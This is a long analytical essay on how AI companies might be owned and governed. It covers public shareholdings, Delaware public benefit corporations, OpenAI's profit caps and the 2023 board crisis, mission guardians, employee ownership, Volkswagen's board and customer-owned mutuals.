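The remaining choice is to forbid the government to vote at all. The 1986 law that created the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement fund of roughly $1 trillion for American federal employees, bars its board and every other government agency from voting its shares, so that no administration can use them against a company. BlackRock and State Street, which manage the money, vote the shares instead. Japan's public pension fund also leaves voting to the private managers it hires. In both countries the ban has kept politicians from voting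 the shares but has given that power to fund managers, who are among the investors that a public stake is meant to counterbalance.

If nobody voted the public's shares, the other shareholders' votes would count for more. At Meta, the Sanders bill would cut Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes to about 30%. But if the fund never voted its half, he would cast about 61% of the remaining votes, the same share as now.

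## Public benefit corporations and profit caps

A company can adopt a public purpose without giving the public any shares. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both did this by registering in Delaware as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. For six years OpenAI also capped what its investors could earn. If rules like these made AI firms serve the public, there would be less reason to take half their shares and appoint commissioners to vote them.

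### What Delaware law asks of directors

Suppose Kestle Ferries became a public benefit corporation. Its charter would have to name at least one public benefit, such as year-round access to the island. The directors would have to balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company materially affects. They could run the winter boat, which loses $30,000 a year, without finding a business reason for it.

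The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets no weights for the interests directors must balance. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could count profit as a third or a fifth of the total. The text would also allow them to count it as nine-tenths.

The law protects directors whether they favour shareholders' profits or the public benefit. A court must accept how they balance the two if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Directors who fail this test but had no conflict will usually pay no damages, because most charters protect them from liability.

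Only shareholders can sue. Directors owe no duty to the people the stated benefit is meant to help, so a passenger without Kestle shares could not sue over the winter boat. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company, which at Kestle means 20 island households. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, or the combined holdings of 2,000 people who, like the translator, each invested $1,000.

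Every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of what it has done for the public benefit. It does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, notes that nobody has to audit it either.

A public benefit corporation can also become an ordinary company again, and Delaware has made this easier. The original law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, required the consent of 90% of each class of shares to adopt the status and two-thirds of each class to drop it. In 2020 Delaware reduced the requirement to a simple majority of the shares for either change, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). Ruth and the mainland investor, who hold 600 of Kestle's 1,000 shares and have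 the votes to choose its board, could therefore abolish the island's guarantee. At Anthropic the co-founders have more than half of the general vote, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust chooses four of the seven directors.

Britain has a stricter form, the community interest company. The law generally limits its dividends to 35% of profits, a regulator supervises it, and its owners cannot turn it back into an ordinary company. Most of these companies are small and local, which suggests that few investors want to put billions of dollars into a company with such limits.

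### The first ruling

Delaware's courts gave no direct guidance on these duties until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower, which lends money to international students. In early 2025 it urgently needed cash, and two funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more in return for the right to convert their old loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would raise the funds' stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%.

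Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but MPower never held one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and some of the shareholders sued.

When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must try to get the best price. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance several interests. The shareholders lost because they had complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer. That concerned just one of the interests the committee had to balance, so it did not show that the directors were uninformed.

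The ruling makes it safer for an AI firm's board to refuse a very high bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused the same offer.

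The same deference would protect a board that accepted a bid from a buyer with no interest in safety. The students MPower exists to help had no part in the case, and nobody asked the court whether the deal was good for them. A shareholder who wanted to raise that question could first demand to see the company's records. Cook pointed out that the plaintiffs could have done this before suing, which might have shown whether the committee had balanced the competing interests at all.

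### How these companies behave

Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations have listed their shares or plan to soon, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a summary by the law firm Weil. They include the glasses company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, concludes that the statute's default rules weaken the commitment that listed benefit corporations appear to make.

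Most other research looks at what the companies report. A professor named Lucas used software to analyse their reports and found that the most extensive came from companies certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that scores firms on their social and environmental record. He concluded that without such outside checks, the legal status can easily become "meaningless virtue signaling", according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023). Companies sampled in Rocca's *Benefit Corporations* (2025) called the accounting for public benefits vague, inconsistent and open to cherry-picking.

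None of this research measured whether benefit corporations do less harm than ordinary companies, and a company can publish a long report without behaving well. Comparing the two would be difficult because founders who already care about a cause are more likely to choose the benefit corporation form. The study of New York's pension funds found that toxic releases fell at the companies the funds had targeted. That is better evidence that owners can reduce a harm than any available evidence that changing a company's legal purpose can.

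Anthropic's purpose is also very broad. Its first charter, in 2021, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents that the software developer Willison (2026) examined. Later versions use the phrase "the long term benefit of humanity", which a director could cite to justify either releasing a model early, because it might help cure diseases, or holding it back.

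When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it repeated this purpose and described a governance structure meant to protect it from financial pressure. Experts told the Associated Press that the filing leaves the company wide freedom in measuring whether it benefits society. The filing does not specify how much profit the company would give up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

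### The cap on OpenAI's investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Donations did not cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 it moved its staff and work into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

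Investors could still become very rich under a profit cap. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could take out up to $1 billion, and anything her stake earned above that would go to the nonprofit.

How much the profit caps were worth to the nonprofit depended on how successful OpenAI became. As an invented, simplified example, suppose that the caps of all investors and staff add up to $250 billion, and that the nonprofit gets nothing until everyone has reached their cap. The nonprofit would then receive money only if OpenAI paid out more than $250 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit 26% of the shares instead.

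| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,750 billion | $1,300 billion |

If OpenAI turns out to be merely a very successful company, its nonprofit gains from the change. If AI becomes as valuable as some of its developers expect, the nonprofit loses trillions of dollars. It received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would offset some of that loss.

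The caps had already become weaker. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, caps of $250 billion would exceed $1.5 trillion by 2035. If OpenAI paid out its first $1 trillion that year, the nonprofit would get none of it.

A cap also changes how much risk investors want. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a cautious plan that would certainly pay out $300 billion and a reckless one with a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Investors and staff with 74% of the shares would get $222 billion from the cautious plan and an average of $370 billion from the reckless one. If their returns were capped at a total of $250 billion, they would get $250 billion from the cautious plan and an average of only $25 billion from the reckless one. Capped investors would therefore prefer the cautious plan even if they cared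 only about money.

The nonprofit would have the opposite incentive. Under the caps, it would get $50 billion from the cautious plan and $475 billion on average from the reckless one. That made it more important that its directors had a duty to the mission rather than to its finances. OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the caps, so nobody knows how investors would have behaved once their returns neared the limit.

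### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter report that concerns about safety and the speed of commercialisation seem to have contributed. Former directors repeated in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

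OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no board seat and learned of Altman's firing only moments before the public did. It publicly supported the new management but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the board could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

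On 19 November the board appointed an outsider as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees had a financial reason to sign, because Thrive had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

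By 22 November the board had given in. Altman returned, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. OpenAI's investors could defeat the board without votes because one of them, Microsoft, could employ the whole staff.

### What replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no profit caps. The nonprofit would become a large shareholder but lose control. The investment company SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on removing the caps. A charity needs its state's consent for a change like this, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not accept the loss of control. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and both attorneys general approved the rest of the plan in October.

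The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation. The attorneys general set several other conditions:

- On safety and security, directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
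- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The Foundation can also veto any change to the company's stated purpose. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can choose their replacements.

On paper, OpenAI's charter goes well beyond Delaware's balancing duty because it requires directors to ignore profit on safety questions. Anthropic's charter doesn't specify how directors should weigh the two. The attorneys general got OpenAI's terms without buying a share, and a 5% public stake with ordinary voting rights would not have been enough to get them.

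The arrangement for applying the rules is weaker, because Altman and all but one of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. The directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The committee's full powers are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has used them.

The Foundation is now also one of the richest charities in the world, with shares worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. It pledged $25 billion, without a timetable, for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. By the end of 2025 it had awarded about $40 million to some 200 community organisations, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The Sanders bill would allow a 5% payout, which on a fund of that size would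 be $6.5 billion a year. The Foundation's wealth is mostly in shares that it cannot easily sell, which may be one reason for the slow start.

This wealth gives its directors a reason to want higher profits that their predecessors hardly had, since they can give more to causes they favour when OpenAI earns more. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit, much as a yearly cheque might make citizens less willing to delay a model.

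Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking their founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he was not a neutral defender of the public. His defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's promises.

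### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter call people like OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Neither investors nor the public can replace them. No one can pay them for results, because nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity. Critics usually say such guardians will do too little for the mission, since they face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff with shares. Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far in pursuing it, harming investors and setting back the mission itself.

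Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors. The board was mainly responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances. For two decades, the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

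In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. Under Israeli law, the licensee could not sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. Several American states sold their Unilever shares, and Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also just published disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both places under its Hebrew and Arabic names, which left Ben & Jerry's directors unable to end the sales.

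Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair of Ben & Jerry's board and two other directors. The other independent directors resigned. They are challenging the changes in court.

OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's second case. Its directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, but Altman was still in charge afterwards, and several of the researchers most worried about safety eventually left. Fried and Reiter found only one other company with such guardians, Anthropic. They think it is safer for investors because a large enough majority of shareholders can remove its trust, a power they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back down if investors strongly oppose their plans. That might alarm someone who wants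 the trust to stop a dangerous model.

One weakness of the argument is that it rests on three companies, one of which has had no crisis. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, as the paper discloses. The claim that OpenAI's board made the company less safe depends on what would have happened if the board had done nothing, and Altman would have stayed in that case too. The departures of researchers may have made OpenAI somewhat less cautious, but some of those researchers might have left anyway.

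A supporter of Ben & Jerry's board could say that it protected the mission for 20 years and failed only when the owner, Unilever, went around it. KLP, a large Norwegian pension company that held Unilever shares, criticised Unilever rather than the board. On this view, the guardians had too little power because they controlled the brand's values but not its contracts. Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement has worked as intended if guardians cost investors money but advance the mission.

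Toner and McCauley concluded from their dismissal that AI firms could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments needed to regulate them, as they argued in The Economist in May 2024.

### Would a public stake supply the missing principal?

Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". A principal is someone an agent acts for and can be replaced by. Under the Sanders bill the commissioners would have a principal of a kind, because the president would appoint them and voters choose the president. But a commissioner who fears dismissal might give in to a president who wants a dangerous model released quickly, while a guardian who answers to nobody can ignore the president.

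The attorneys general of Delaware and California are already a partial principal for OpenAI. Voters in those two states elect them, which leaves out almost nine in ten Americans. An elected attorney general can protect voters at the expense of the people a charity is supposed to serve, as happened in Pennsylvania in 2002. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and uses the income to run a school for poor children, decided to sell the company. People in the company's hometown feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court, and the trustees gave up the sale. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that this cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust was the largest shareholder, so much of the loss fell on the school.

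A public shareholder could make more use of benefit-corporation law than anyone does now. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and few investors want to spend money arguing that their company favors profit too much, but a public fund might. With $2 million of Anthropic's shares, even non-voting ones, it could seek the company's records and ask a court whether the directors had considered the public before releasing a model. It would probably lose if the minutes showed that they had, but directors who expect someone to read the minutes have a reason to discuss the public's interests. Any city's pension fund could hold that many shares, so a national fund would not be necessary.

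Public benefit corporation status would also help a public owner that did have control. If the public owned half of an ordinary company and chose its directors, the other shareholders could sue those directors for giving up profit to benefit the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to make that trade, so at an AI firm with this status they already have much of the freedom that the Sanders bill would give the fund's representatives, but no owner who wants them to use it.

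Neither a public owner nor a legal purpose would have solved the problem that OpenAI's board faced in November 2023. If a federal commission dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff could still threaten to leave for Microsoft. That threat would be weaker if the commission held half of every large AI company, because it would be on Microsoft's board too. But employees could still join a company abroad or start one small enough to escape the tax, and investors would probably be glad to fund it.

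## Employee ownership and mutuals

Workers own shares in thousands of companies and elect directors in others, and some companies belong entirely to their customers. Decades of research on these arrangements offer better evidence than the AI firms do on how a company behaves when its owners want something besides a financial return. Few of the studies measure effects on anyone other than the firm and its owners.

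### When workers own shares

Suppose the ten crew members of a ferry company own 5% of it in equal shares. If a deckhand mends a ramp himself and saves the company $1,000, the crew's shares gain $50 and his own gain $5. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each worker makes all of the extra effort but gets little of the reward. Shares might still change how people work, since workers who own part of the company may watch for colleagues who slack.

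Employee ownership has a positive but very small average effect on firm performance. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee ownership and firm performance*, combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in performance between firms. The gain in profits depends on how much profits vary from firm to firm, so the correlation alone does not support the paper's suggestion that a firm with $1 million in profits might gain $40,000. The correlation was 0.02 in American samples and 0.06 elsewhere. In the 37 samples that recorded how much of the firm the workers owned, a bigger stake did not strengthen the effect.

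In a 2014 study, E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet used US Census Bureau records to follow listed companies before and after they set up share plans for most of their workers. Plans that held less than 5% of the stock raised both pay and the company's value to shareholders, at least in firms with a moderate number of workers. The gains were weaker in firms with so many workers that free-riding was hard to prevent. Larger plans had little effect on average. Many companies had adopted them to save cash by paying workers in shares, or to place stock with owners who would oppose a takeover.

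More than 100 studies generally link employee ownership to higher productivity and pay, steadier jobs and longer-lived firms, according to IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance*. It is hard to show that employee ownership causes these outcomes, because a company that already treats its workers well may be more likely to give them shares.

The studies that O'Boyle and colleagues combined used measures such as output per worker, return on assets, share returns and growth, which don't capture effects on outsiders. By these measures, a firm that raised its profits by dumping waste in a river would count as a success.

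### When workers sit on the board

German law gives workers board seats whether or not they own shares. A German company has a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, and a management board, which runs the business. From 1952, almost every stock corporation, however small, had to let its workers elect a third of its supervisory board. In August 1994, parliament dropped this rule for new companies with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Small companies that registered just before the change must therefore still reserve these seats for workers, while similar ones that registered a few days later need not.

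In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used social security records to compare workers' pay at companies that registered within two years before and after the change. Depending on the method, pay was 0.4% to 2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They could rule out an effect above 4%. Workers' share of the firms' income did not rise.

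The companies with worker directors had more buildings and machinery, although opponents had predicted that owners would stop investing for fear that workers would take the gains. Each worker also produced 2% to 8% more, and there was no sign of lost jobs.

Results from other countries are similar. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report small gains in pay and larger gains in productivity after Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. Across ten reforms in European countries, they found no significant effect on wage growth, workers' share of national income or economic growth, though country-level estimates are imprecise. They mainly attribute this to worker directors almost always holding a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European firms also consult their workers informally, so a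 formal seat adds less.

A public fund with a minority of seats would be in the same position. If the Sanders bill gave it three of Anthropic's seven board seats, it would have a larger share of the board than the German workers in this study had, but it could still lose every vote.

There is a little evidence on how worker representation affects people outside the company. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols found in 2019 that German companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to set targets for cutting pollution and to publish reports on their social responsibility. Companies can set targets without meeting them, though. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices ranked Volkswagen first among carmakers, days before American regulators accused it of cheating on emissions tests.

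### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's workers have much more power than those in the small firms that Jäger and colleagues studied. They elect half of its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, is a large shareholder. The votes and seats looked like this when the scandal broke in 2015:

| Group | Share of the stock | Share of the votes | Seats on the 20-member board |
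| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porsche and Piëch families | 31.5% | 50.7% | 5 |
| Lower Saxony | 12.4% | 20% | 2 |
| Qatar's state investment fund | 15.4% | 17% | 2 |
| Other shareholders | About 41% | About 12% | 1 |
| Workers and their unions | None as a group | None as a group | 10 |

Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* explains that the chair breaks ties and is usually a shareholder representative. But the workers and the state together have 12 of the 20 seats, enough to choose the managers without the families. They used that power in spring 2015, when the chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The workers' leaders, the state's premier and some of Piëch's own relatives backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned.

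In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They realised that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still make a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put the software in about 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

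Some parts began to fail around 2012, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining them. They improved the software so that the cars spent less time in that mode, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. West Virginia University researchers published the gap between laboratory and road emissions in March 2014, and Volkswagen employees misled regulators for another 18 months. The scandal has cost the company more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

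Most of the people who breathed the fumes had no say in the company. In 2017, researchers led by Guillaume Chossière at MIT estimated that the excess pollution from affected cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe, 500 of them in Germany. Lower Saxony, the state that owned the shares, has about a tenth of Germany's population, so if the German deaths were spread evenly, about 50 of the 1,200 were there.

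Nobody has shown that the worker directors or the politicians knew about the software, so the question is why a board with so many powerful members failed to find it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), by the governance scholar Charles Elson and two co-authors, blames an alliance between Piëch, who wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker, the workers, who wanted jobs, and the state, which wanted jobs for its voters. Growth served all three, so none of them had much reason to ask how the company was achieving it. INSEAD Knowledge's *VW What Happened and What Happens Next* makes a related criticism, that the board put the interests of shareholders and employees ahead of the company's long-term needs.

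In *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen*, Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, rejects the idea that giving employees a voice caused the failure. She points out that Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after a huge accounting fraud, had no worker directors. She attributes Volkswagen's troubles to expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture and a tight group of family and state owners. She also thinks managers, owners and employee representatives probably formed an informal coalition, so she and Elson disagree less about what happened than about how much to blame the workers' board seats.

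A third explanation is that the whole industry cheated, whoever owned the firms. This has looked weaker since July 2026, when the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used illegal defeat devices (Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*). The court did find some faults among the 20 sample cars it examined, and the claimants' lawyers plan to seek permission to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). But Volkswagen was not the only company accused. Cummins, an American engine maker with ordinary investors and no worker directors, agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over alleged defeat devices in pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing.

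One company's case is not enough to show which explanation is right. Fraud also happens at firms that investors control, so it would be unfair to blame this one on worker and state ownership. But those forms of ownership did nothing to prevent it, and a public shareholder that was supposed to care about more than profit cared mostly about local jobs.

On jobs, the structure works as its supporters intended. A 1960 law requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a plant, so the workers' ten members can block either. In June 2026, Volkswagen planned to close German plants and cut around 100,000 jobs, nearly double its earlier figure, while its shares traded near a 16-year low. Steitz and Waldersee note in *Explainer-Volkswagen Law* that the law does not mention closures, but that the workers' representatives can in practice veto far-reaching plans for the factories.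 A public fund that held half an AI firm might similarly be effective at protecting local jobs, for example by keeping open a data centre in a senator's home state.

### Staff shareholders at AI firms

AI researchers own far more of their employers than car workers do. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

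Suppose a researcher has $10 million in her firm's shares, and a safety delay would lower their value by 10%, costing her $1 million. If she values her own life at $13 million, the figure American regulators use for a life saved, she would come out ahead only if the delay cut her chance of dying by more than about 8 percentage points. A colleague with no shares would gain from any reduction. Many researchers care about other people's lives too, and some joined these companies because they feared AI, but their shares still give them a financial reason to oppose delays.

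Employees who have already sold shares have less to lose from a delay and can afford to resign in protest, but those waiting for the next sale have a reason to avoid trouble until it happens. OpenAI's staff were in the second position in November 2023.

Companies can also use employees' shares to keep them quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it.

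Some staff have spoken out anyway. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter arguing that AI firms had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and asking them to protect people who raise safety concerns. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI firms supported a Californian safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, but the governor vetoed it. In February 2026, when the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits.

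None of these letters asked a company to slow down, which would have cost the signatories the most. Only small minorities of employees signed them, whereas about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter that brought Altman back. The comparison is loose, because in 2023 the staff thought OpenAI might disappear. Employees did make Google give up business in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and the company decided not to renew it. Many of them owned Google stock, but they won because they were hard to replace, not through their votes as shareholders.

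Pledging equity to charity weakens an employee's personal motive to raise the share price more than it weakens her overall motive. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity and that the company would match them. If the researcher with $10 million has pledged half, the same delay costs her $500,000 and her chosen charities $500,000, or $1 million if the company matches her gift share for share. Like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, she may want a higher share price so she can give more away.

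Nobody has measured how much owning shares changes employees' views, and it would be difficult, because the people who worry most about AI may never join these firms or may leave early. The effect matters most at Anthropic, where employees may decide the outcome if the co-founders and the trust disagree. Money lost to caution would come out of employees' own savings, and siding with the co-founders would be a version of the alliance between workers and managers that Kim and Ouimet found behind many large share plans.

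### When customer ownership works

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, explained in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why investors own most large companies while customers own some electricity suppliers and workers own most law firms. He starts from everyone who deals with a firm, such as lenders, workers, suppliers and customers, and asks which group could own it at the lowest total cost. The cost when group j owns the firm is

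O<sub>j</sub> + Σ M<sub>ij</sub>

where O<sub>j</sub> is what it costs group j to run the firm as its owners, M<sub>ij</sub> is what it costs another group i to deal with that firm through ordinary contracts, and the sum covers every group except the owners.

Suppose a company called Kestle runs an island's only ferry, and its investors charge so much that islanders give up trips worth $20,000 a year to them. The investors also spend $3,000 a year supervising the managers, so investor ownership costs $23,000 a year. If the islanders owned the ferry, they would not overcharge themselves, but the 400 households would spend $8,000 worth of time and money on meetings and accounts, and lenders would charge $5,000 more because there would be no investors to absorb losses. Customer ownership would cost $13,000, so it is better. If a second ferry company forced fares down, the $20,000 loss would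 disappear and investor ownership would cost only $3,000.

Customers gain the most from owning a firm when they have no other supplier or cannot judge what they are buying. Hansmann's example of the second problem is early life insurance, where families paid premiums for decades but could not tell whether the insurer would still have the money when someone died. An insurer without outside shareholders had less reason to gamble with their premiums.

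Owners find it harder to make decisions together when their interests differ. If 150 of Kestle's households need a boat at seven to get to work and 250 retired ones want it at noon, they will spend their meetings arguing about the timetable. The larger group may win each time, or a few people with strong views may take over because everyone else stops coming. Investors in the same class of shares mostly want to make money, and Hansmann thinks this shared interest is one of the great advantages of investor ownership. O'Boyle and colleagues cite his view that employee ownership works better among similar workers, such as partners in a law firm.

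United Airlines tried employee ownership with dissimilar groups of workers. In 1994, its pilots, machinists and some other staff accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company, while the flight attendants stayed out. The groups never agreed on how to use their power, and in summer 2000 the pilots refused overtime until they got a large raise, which led to thousands of cancelled flights. The airline went bankrupt in 2002, but its ownership was only part of the cause, because the attacks of September 2001 had hurt every American airline.

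Citizens' interests differ far more than those of United's staff did. A fund owned by all citizens would belong both to translators and to people whose firms replace them, and under Hansmann's account it will govern badly wherever those owners disagree. It will govern best where they agree, and nearly all of them agree on avoiding a catastrophe.

### Vanguard and other mutuals

A mutual is a company owned by its customers or members, with no outside shareholders. Vanguard has a version of this structure, in which investors own the funds and the funds own the management company, which charges them roughly what it costs to run. Its average fee is well under 0.1% of savings a year, several times lower than the industry's. This fits Hansmann's account well, because every customer of an index fund wants low fees and accurate tracking.

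Vanguard's customers own it but have little part in running it. Fund investors elected trustees in 2017 and did not vote on them again until 2025. Customers' choices among Vanguard's voting policies show that they disagree with one another on issues that concern other people's welfare. In 2024, Vanguard supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on at American companies. Although it serves its customers very well, it has therefore been no more helpful to outsiders than its investor-owned rivals.

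Electric co-operatives are a clearer example of the same thing. In 1935, only about one American farm in ten had power from a utility, because private companies did not think the lines would be profitable. The federal government lent money to farmer-owned co-operatives, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity. These co-operatives now supply about 42 million people. They have long relied on coal for a larger share of their power than the country as a whole, partly because federal policy favoured coal when they were building plants in the 1970s. Some of the soot from producing their members' cheap power reaches people downwind who belong to other utilities.

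Mutuals can fail their members when the members' interests conflict. Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer, had promised about 90,000 customers a minimum rate for turning their savings into a pension. When interest rates fell, the promise became very expensive, and the directors cut those customers' bonuses to protect the other members. In July 2000, Britain's highest court ruled that the directors could not do this, which cost the insurer about £1.5 billion. It had no outside shareholders, so the other members bore the loss. The insurer closed to new customers that December and cut the value of many policies by about 16% the next summer.

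### Why members sell

Many mutuals have disappeared because their members voted to end them. British building societies, which take savings and lend for houses, had reserves that were built up over generations and that no living member had paid for. A society that converted into a company could hand those reserves to current members as shares. When Halifax converted in 1997, more than seven million members received shares worth over £2,000 on average. People opened small accounts at other societies in the hope of a windfall, and newspapers called these savers carpetbaggers.

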